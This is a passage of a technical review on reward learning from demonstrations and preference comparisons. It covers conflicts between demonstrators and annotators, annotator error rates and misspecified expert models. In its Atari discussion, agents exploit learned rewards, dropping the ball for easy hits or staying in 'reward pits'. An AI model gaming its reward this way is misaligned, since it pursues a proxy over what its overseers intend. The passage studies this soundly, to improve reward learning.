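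This is close to DAgger and shares its drawback of needing an expert throughout training. Robot developers may accept this more readily because somebody often has to supervise the robot anyway, and because an operator at the controls can correct a mistake without describing it.

### Separating the feedback from everything else

WebGPT, InstructGPT and the playroom agents all began reinforcement learning from a policy that already imitated people. Their results show that feedback can improve such a policy, but not whether feedback alone would have been enough. It fairly clearly would not have been for WebGPT, because the model couldn't operate the browser before fine-tuning. This is less clear for InstructGPT, because its base model could already write text, and in later experiments by Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, a preference reward without demonstrations improved chat a great deal.

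The effects of demonstrations and later feedback are harder to separate in the newer systems. In NorthCUA, automatic checks select the demonstrations and later reward the agent, so the checks would still shape the demonstrations if the reinforcement learning stage were removed. In RECAP, each correction adds a new demonstration. The reported gains can support each training method as a whole, but they can't be used to estimate how much human preference comparisons would add.

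Starting each method from the same policy can at least keep differences in the demonstrations from affecting the result. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, does this for its own method and two others, including a version of RECAP, using a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections. The methods still differ in what experience they use, how they use human corrections and how they update the policy. To measure the value of comparisons, researchers would also need to hold those choices fixed and use the same amount of human time for comparisons in one group of runs as for corrections in another.

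## Whether the demonstrator and the annotator want the same thing

The 2018 setup treats the game tester who recorded the demonstrations and the annotators who compared the clips as one person with one intention. If they disagree about what good play looks like, the agent learns from people with different goals, and no step of the training checks for this.

### What the combination assumes

Combining demonstrations with preference comparisons involves five assumptions. A designer relies on each one more or less depending on whether the demonstrations train only the policy or also help train the reward model.

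| Assumption | Demonstrations train only the policy | Both channels train the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The expert and the annotator have the same intention | Helpful, but the reward follows the annotator | Necessary |
| The intention stays the same | From the first comparison to the last | From the first demonstration to the last comparison |
| The expert acts well by it | Well enough to reach situations worth judging | Well enough that better behaviour is also more likely |
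| The annotator judges clips by summed reward | Necessary | Necessary |
| The reward model can represent the intention from what it observes | Necessary | Necessary, and it must also explain the expert's behaviour |

A designer who uses demonstrations only to train the policy can accept an expert whose goal differs slightly from the annotator's, since later training on the annotator's reward can correct the policy. But there are limits, and the tester's poor driving in Enduro still did harm.

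If the demonstrations also train the reward model, a single reward has to explain both what the expert did and what the annotator answered. Some theoretical work makes this condition very strict. Like Macuglia and colleagues, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats every demonstration as optimal under one true reward, a weighted sum of features as in DemPref. The weights $w$ must therefore satisfy

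$$w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D) \ge w \cdot \Phi(\xi')$$

for the demonstration $\xi^D$ and every other trajectory $\xi'$ that starts from the same situation. The paper proves that comparisons narrow down the weights further than demonstrations do, because people can also compare trajectories with different starting points.

But if the annotator prefers one of the alternatives to the demonstration, the weights must also satisfy the opposite inequality, which leaves only weights that rate the two trajectories equally. A single disagreement would therefore rule out both the expert's reward and the annotator's. Methods that allow for noisy choices, such as DemPref, produce a compromise instead.

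Both approaches fit a reward model to comparisons, so both depend on the assumptions about summed reward and about what the reward model can represent. In Atari, the reward model's input is four frames, which cover about a quarter of a second. An annotator can tell from a 1.7-second clip that the agent is walking back and forth, but no group of four frames shows it. To fit the annotator's dislike of this behavior, the predicted reward then has to depend on something else on the screen, such as the corridor where it happened.

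### What human annotators taught the Atari agents

Ibarz and colleagues tested human annotators in the setup with demonstrations but no automatic labels, using 6,800 and 3,400 comparisons. In most games, the agents did about as well as with the synthetic annotator. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The results with 6,800 human comparisons come from a single run per game, so small differences mean little.

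With a synthetic annotator, an agent can score badly because the reward model fits the answers poorly or because the policy fails to maximise the learned reward. With human annotators, it can also score badly because they make mistakes or want something other than a high score. To investigate, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agree perfectly, the points lie on a straight line.

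In Enduro, the learned reward agreed well with the score for both kinds of annotator. In Q\*bert, the contractors missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the learned reward still followed the score over 1,000 steps. These annotators seem to have wanted what the score rewards but judged it less precisely.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths, although deaths don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. An agent has to die many times to learn to get past the game's traps, but it can avoid most deaths by staying where it is. Most clips contain no points, so a death was probably the clearest difference the annotators could use to compare two clips.

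This is hard to call an error, since every lost life brings the end of the game closer. Even the synthetic annotator didn't judge by the score alone, because the researchers added a penalty for the game ending, except in Pong.

In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit after the restart. A 1.7-second clip may well end before a hit leads to a point, so contractors who followed their instructions to judge only the visible outcome may have had little besides hits to reward. In Pong, the agent also improved significantly with more human comparisons, although it needed very few synthetic ones. This suggests that the annotators' different goal wasn't the whole problem, because more comparisons should otherwise have taught the agent the wrong goal more thoroughly.

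The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These hints created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, although one might expect them to help in games that are hard to explore.

The form of the reward model probably explains why these hints became traps. If annotators like clips of the agent heading for a ladder, the agent can keep earning reward by staying near the ladder, just as it could by hovering near a key. A safer way to give hints is potential shaping, which adds

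$$\gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, where $h$ measures how promising a situation is. As Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, this addition never changes which of two policies is better. Let $h$ be 1 near the ladder and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent gains 0.99 when it arrives, loses 0.01 for every step it stays, and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these add up to zero. The playroom agents' reward for changes in utility is close to this form, but the Atari annotators had no way to give a hint of this kind.

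### Separating mistakes from different goals

Ibarz and colleagues observed that their annotators answered 5% to 10% of comparisons wrongly. In training, they allowed for 10% of answers being random, which corresponds to a 5% error rate because half of random answers are right by chance. The annotators' error rate was therefore one to two times the rate allowed for.

To measure the effect of these mistakes, the researchers made the synthetic annotator give wrong answers at various rates, in the same setup the human annotators had used. Error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but seriously hurt the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result in that game, while the poor results in Pong and Breakout probably come mostly from what the annotators chose to reward.

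Random annotator mistakes do less damage than a consistent difference in preferences because they partly cancel out. If one clip is clearly better and the annotator picks the wrong one 10% of the time, most comparisons still favor the better clip. But an annotator who values hits over points gives the same kind of answer every time, so additional comparisons only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

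This cancelling requires enough informative answers to outweigh the mistakes. Suppose 2% of clips in Montezuma's Revenge include any points. About 270 of 6,800 random pairs would then contain a scoring clip. The remaining pairs should be ties, but if the annotator wrongly picks a winner in 10% of them, the reward model would learn from about 650 meaningless preferences, more than twice the number of useful ones.

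The percentages also don't clearly separate annotators' mistakes from their goals. If the researchers counted every answer that contradicted the score as a mistake, the 5% to 10% would include some answers in which an annotator deliberately penalised a death.

### When the channels conflict

Suppose an expert chose action A over action B in eight of ten demonstrations, but the annotator preferred B in three of four comparisons. In sequential training, the policy first learns odds of 4 to 1 for A from the demonstrations. The comparisons give A odds of 1 to 3. With $\beta = 1$, the final odds are the product of the two, 4 to 3, so the agent chooses A 57% of the time. Joint training pools the 14 choices, nine of which favour A, so the agent chooses A 64% of the time.

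Neither method reveals that the expert and the annotator disagreed. A designer can't tell from the finished policy alone either, because two people who agree can produce the same policy. If the expert had chosen A six times out of ten and the annotator had preferred A three times out of four, joint training would also pool nine choices of A out of 14.

With so few choices, the disagreement could be due to chance. If the expert and the annotator had the same standard, a split at least this lopsided would happen about one time in ten. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the probability would be less than one in a million, yet the two methods would still give 57% and 64%. The designer could easily test for a conflict here, but would have to do so before combining the data.

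The pooled result also depends on how much of each kind of feedback the designer collects. If the designer keeps the ten demonstrations but collects 40 comparisons instead of four, and B still wins three quarters of them, only 18 of the 50 choices favour A and the agent chooses it 36% of the time. The policy has switched from mostly A to mostly B, although people's preferences are the same. With sequential training, the agent still chooses A 57% of the time, because that method uses the proportions within each kind of feedback and ignores the number of choices.

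Li and colleagues argue for pooling partly on the grounds that it reduces random variation. With two actions, if $p$ is the true probability of choosing A, the variance of the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n_D + n_P},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons. But the derivation assumes that the expert and the annotator share the same $p$. If the expert's is 80% and the annotator's is 25%, more data makes the result more precise without bringing it closer to what either of them wants.

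### Experiments with agreement built in

Many experiments can't reveal conflicts between the demonstrator and the annotator, because the researchers generated both kinds of feedback from one fixed reward. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, which introduced LEOPARD, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) trained an agent on the true reward to produce the demonstrations. A program then compared clips by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the same reward, so its judgments matched the formula's assumptions exactly.

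Macuglia and colleagues also based both demonstrations and comparisons on the true reward, and Li and colleagues took the demonstrations for their smaller language models from the comparison dataset. In both cases, the two kinds of feedback were very unlikely to reflect different goals.

The evidence for joint training, for BRIDGE and from the DemPref simulations is limited because the gains from adding demonstrations all depend on the expert's behaviour reflecting the annotator's reward. If it reflects a different reward, extra demonstrations make the learned reward worse.

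In the Atari experiments, a person gave the demonstrations, so they could conflict with the game score, as they did in Enduro and Breakout. But in most runs the annotator judged by almost the same standard that the researchers used to measure success. The finding that demonstrations help an agent reach the first points in Montezuma's Revenge is fairly reliable, because it depends mainly on the demonstrator being able to get through the game and little on whether the demonstrator and annotator agree. The scores that agents reached with a synthetic annotator are weaker evidence of what human annotators could have taught them.

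User studies come closer to testing the assumption that demonstrations and preferences express the same intention. In the study with the real robot arm, each participant both demonstrated the task and answered DemPref's questions. But the researchers told everyone what the arm should do, so the participants were less likely to want different things. InstructGPT's contractors also supplied both demonstrations and comparisons, but there were about 40 of them, so the data still combined many people's preferences.

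### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Demonstrations alone can't show whether the expert has a different goal from the annotator or simply performs badly, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer can learn only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and for every possible reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy. Even perfect knowledge of what a person does in every situation therefore rules out no goals.

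Several explanations fit the tester's movements in the lost Pong games equally well. The most obvious is that the tester wanted to win and made mistakes. The tester could also have wanted to make exactly those movements and planned perfectly, hated those movements and always chosen the worst option, or had no goal and followed a fixed routine. Recording more games wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same play.

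A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy. The absurd ones add only a few short instructions to that, while the sensible one also has to describe the person's particular biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner also barely changes the length of the program, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true reward. (The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a settled definition of one.)

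They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone. People apparently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

Preference comparisons don't remove the problem of separating a demonstrator's mistakes from their goals, because an annotator's answers are behaviour too. In practice, the Bradley–Terry formula supplies the normative assumption that people usually prefer the better clip. If annotators then prefer clips in which the agent wins at Pong, a designer can reasonably interpret the demonstrator's losses as mistakes. But this interpretation assumes that the demonstrator and the annotators want the same thing, so the designer can't use the same comparisons to prove that they do.

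### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

A learner that assumes a specific planner avoids this impossibility, but the assumption is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate study what happens when it is slightly wrong. Suppose the true planner $g$ turns the person's reward $R^*$ into behaviour, while the learner assumes a planner $f$. The learner then settles on a reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

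They ask how far $R_h$ can be from $R^*$. Their distance measure ignores differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, such as doubling every reward. It runs from 0, when both rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. They analyze the three most common assumptions about experts, including that experts act optimally and that they choose noisily, with better actions exponentially more likely. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can produce very large errors in the reward.

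Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, that have no later consequences. If she picks A 51% of the time, the inferred reward under the noisy-choice model is slightly higher for A. If a small habit, such as favouring the nearer button, reduces this to 49%, the inferred reward is higher for B. Her behaviour has changed by only two percentage points, but the inferred reward now ranks every policy in the opposite order, so the distance is 1. The distance can be this large even when the error matters little, because if the two actions are almost equally good, choosing the worse one loses little reward.

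An error about how much the expert values the future can do more harm. Suppose she discounts rewards by 10% per step, so a reward of 2 points in ten steps is worth only 0.70 points to her now, and she takes 1 point now instead. A learner that assumes a discount of 1% per step, as in Atari, would infer from her choice that the later reward is worth at most about 1.1 points, not 2. An agent trained on that estimate would keep undervaluing the later reward.

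These results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. They matter mostly for methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. A designer who uses demonstrations only to start the policy infers no goal from them, so a wrong model of the expert can't distort the reward in this way. This is probably the best argument for keeping the demonstrations separate from the preference comparisons when the expert is unreliable.

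### Summed reward or regret

Learning from comparisons also requires a model of how people judge clips. The usual model assumes they judge a clip by its summed reward, which may be wrong even for careful annotators. Knox and colleagues have proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point, taking into account the situation at the end of the clip.

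Suppose crossing a finish line is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. In the first clip, the agent starts one step from the line but wanders and takes four steps to cross. Its total is 6 when it could have been 9, so the regret is 3. In the second clip, the agent starts eight steps away and runs straight towards the line for four steps before the clip ends. Its total is −4, but it can still earn 6 from there, which gives 2 altogether. This is the best possible result from eight steps away, so the regret is 0. An annotator who judges by summed reward prefers the first clip, while one who judges by regret prefers the second.

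If annotators judge by regret and the training assumes summed reward, the reward model will learn to treat signs of good play as valuable in themselves. This resembles what happened in Pong, where a good return earns nothing immediately but keeps the point winnable. The contractors may therefore have wanted the agent to win and preferred the clips where it was playing well. The same could be true of the exploration clips. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failures to annotators trying to shape the reward, but their data can't distinguish this from annotators simply judging by regret.

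Asking the annotators to compare whole games that start in the same way could help show whether they really have a different goal. No reward can be gained after a game ends, so summed reward and regret rank these games the same way. If the annotators still preferred games with more hits to games with more points, their goal would be different.

### Estimating how reliable each person is

A method can account for imperfect people by estimating how reliable each of them is. Brown and colleagues multiply the rewards in their formula by a rationality coefficient $\beta_j$ for each piece of feedback $j$. This coefficient works like $\beta^D$, which DemPref's designer sets by hand. Feedback of the same type from the same person gets the same coefficient.

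Estimating these coefficients from the feedback itself can hide a conflict by attributing the disagreement to the annotator's incompetence. In the earlier example, the expert favours A by 8 to 2 and the annotator favours B by 3 to 1. If both coefficients can take any non-negative value, the best fit sets the annotator's to zero. The reward then favours A, which explains the demonstrations, and the model treats the annotator's four answers as coin flips. This fit makes the data almost four times as likely as the pooled answer does, mostly because there are more demonstrations than comparisons.

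If the coefficients can also be negative, two explanations fit equally well. Either A is better and the annotator tends to pick the worse option, or B is better and the expert tends to pick the worse one. These are the reversed pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. To avoid guessing, a designer could measure each person's reliability on a task with a known goal, such as a game they must play or judge strictly by its score.

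The LEOPARD loss offers a rough warning of contradictions in the feedback. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss falls below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking. If one person ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, those two rankings alone contribute at least 1.39, so the loss can't fall below the threshold. But a loss above the threshold doesn't prove that two people disagree, because the cause could also be one careless annotator who contradicts herself or a reward model that fits the data badly.

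### Keeping more than one reward

Another response is to keep a broad range of possible rewards when two sources of information conflict, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2021) proposed. Suppose A is worth 1 to the expert and −1 to the annotator, B is worth the reverse, and a third action, C, is worth 0.6 to both. If the learner considers the two rewards equally likely, A and B each have an expected value of 0, so it chooses C. A policy that mixes A and B would regularly do something that one of the two people dislikes. However, according to Brown and colleagues, the method needs a lot of computation and works only for small problems with linear rewards.

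*LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate reward model for each teacher. In a simulated running task, two teachers weighted the same two objectives differently. One teacher's weights ranged from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 in the hardest version, and the other's were the reverse. At every level of conflict, the method achieved over 90% of the return from training on the teachers' true rewards. In a hopping task, it achieved 81% to 87% at the mildest level and 86% to 97% at the next. The teachers were simulated and gave only preference feedback, so these tests don't show how well the method would handle a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons.

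*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. Each value has its own reward component, and a person's overall reward is a weighted sum of the components. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the tester and the contractors could agree on what counts as a point and a death, and differ only in how much weight they give deaths.

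They tested this in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the route task, correlations between the values made it harder to learn how much weight a person gives each one. A similar problem would arise in Atari if deaths usually coincided with missed points, because disliking one would look like disliking the other.

Individual annotators can also be torn between objectives. The 2018 program discarded pairs that the annotator couldn't compare, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats an annotator's sense of an inherent conflict as information. If one car drives faster and another drives more safely, the difficulty of choosing suggests that each is better on a different objective. The method gives every alternative a separate utility for each objective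 and learns a reward with several components.

Keeping several rewards preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to decide how the agent should behave. A designer can decide this at the start by choosing whose intention counts. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes feedback in which one person, the judge, compares two sets of demonstrations, usually recorded by other people. The learner infers only the judge's reward, whatever the demonstrators wanted. In Atari, the contractors could compare the tester's games with another player's. The demonstrations would then affect the learned reward without any assumption that the tester shared the contractors' intention.

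### Intentions that change

A person's intention can also change during training, especially when a run with human annotators takes more than ten days. Li and colleagues acknowledge that preferences evolve, but their objective fits one fixed reward to all the data. The 2018 method likewise keeps every comparison and uses old and new ones equally often.

Suppose an annotator decides halfway through the 50 million training steps that deaths no longer matter. By then, she has made about 5,200 of her 6,800 comparisons. Even at the end of training, the comparisons based on her old standard outnumber those based on her new one by more than three to one. The demonstrations also stay in the replay buffer, whatever she now thinks of them.

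The designer could give recent comparisons more weight, but early comparisons often contain the only evidence about bad behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. If the early comparisons get too little weight, the reward model may stop giving that behaviour low scores, and the agent may return to it.

Before discarding anything, the designer could show the annotator some old pairs again. An annotator who makes random mistakes 5% to 10% of the time would contradict her own earlier answer on roughly 10% to 18% of clear pairs, even if her standard stayed the same. A much higher rate would suggest that her standard has changed. The designer could also show the contractors' pairs to the game tester and use the same comparison to test whether the expert and the annotators agree.
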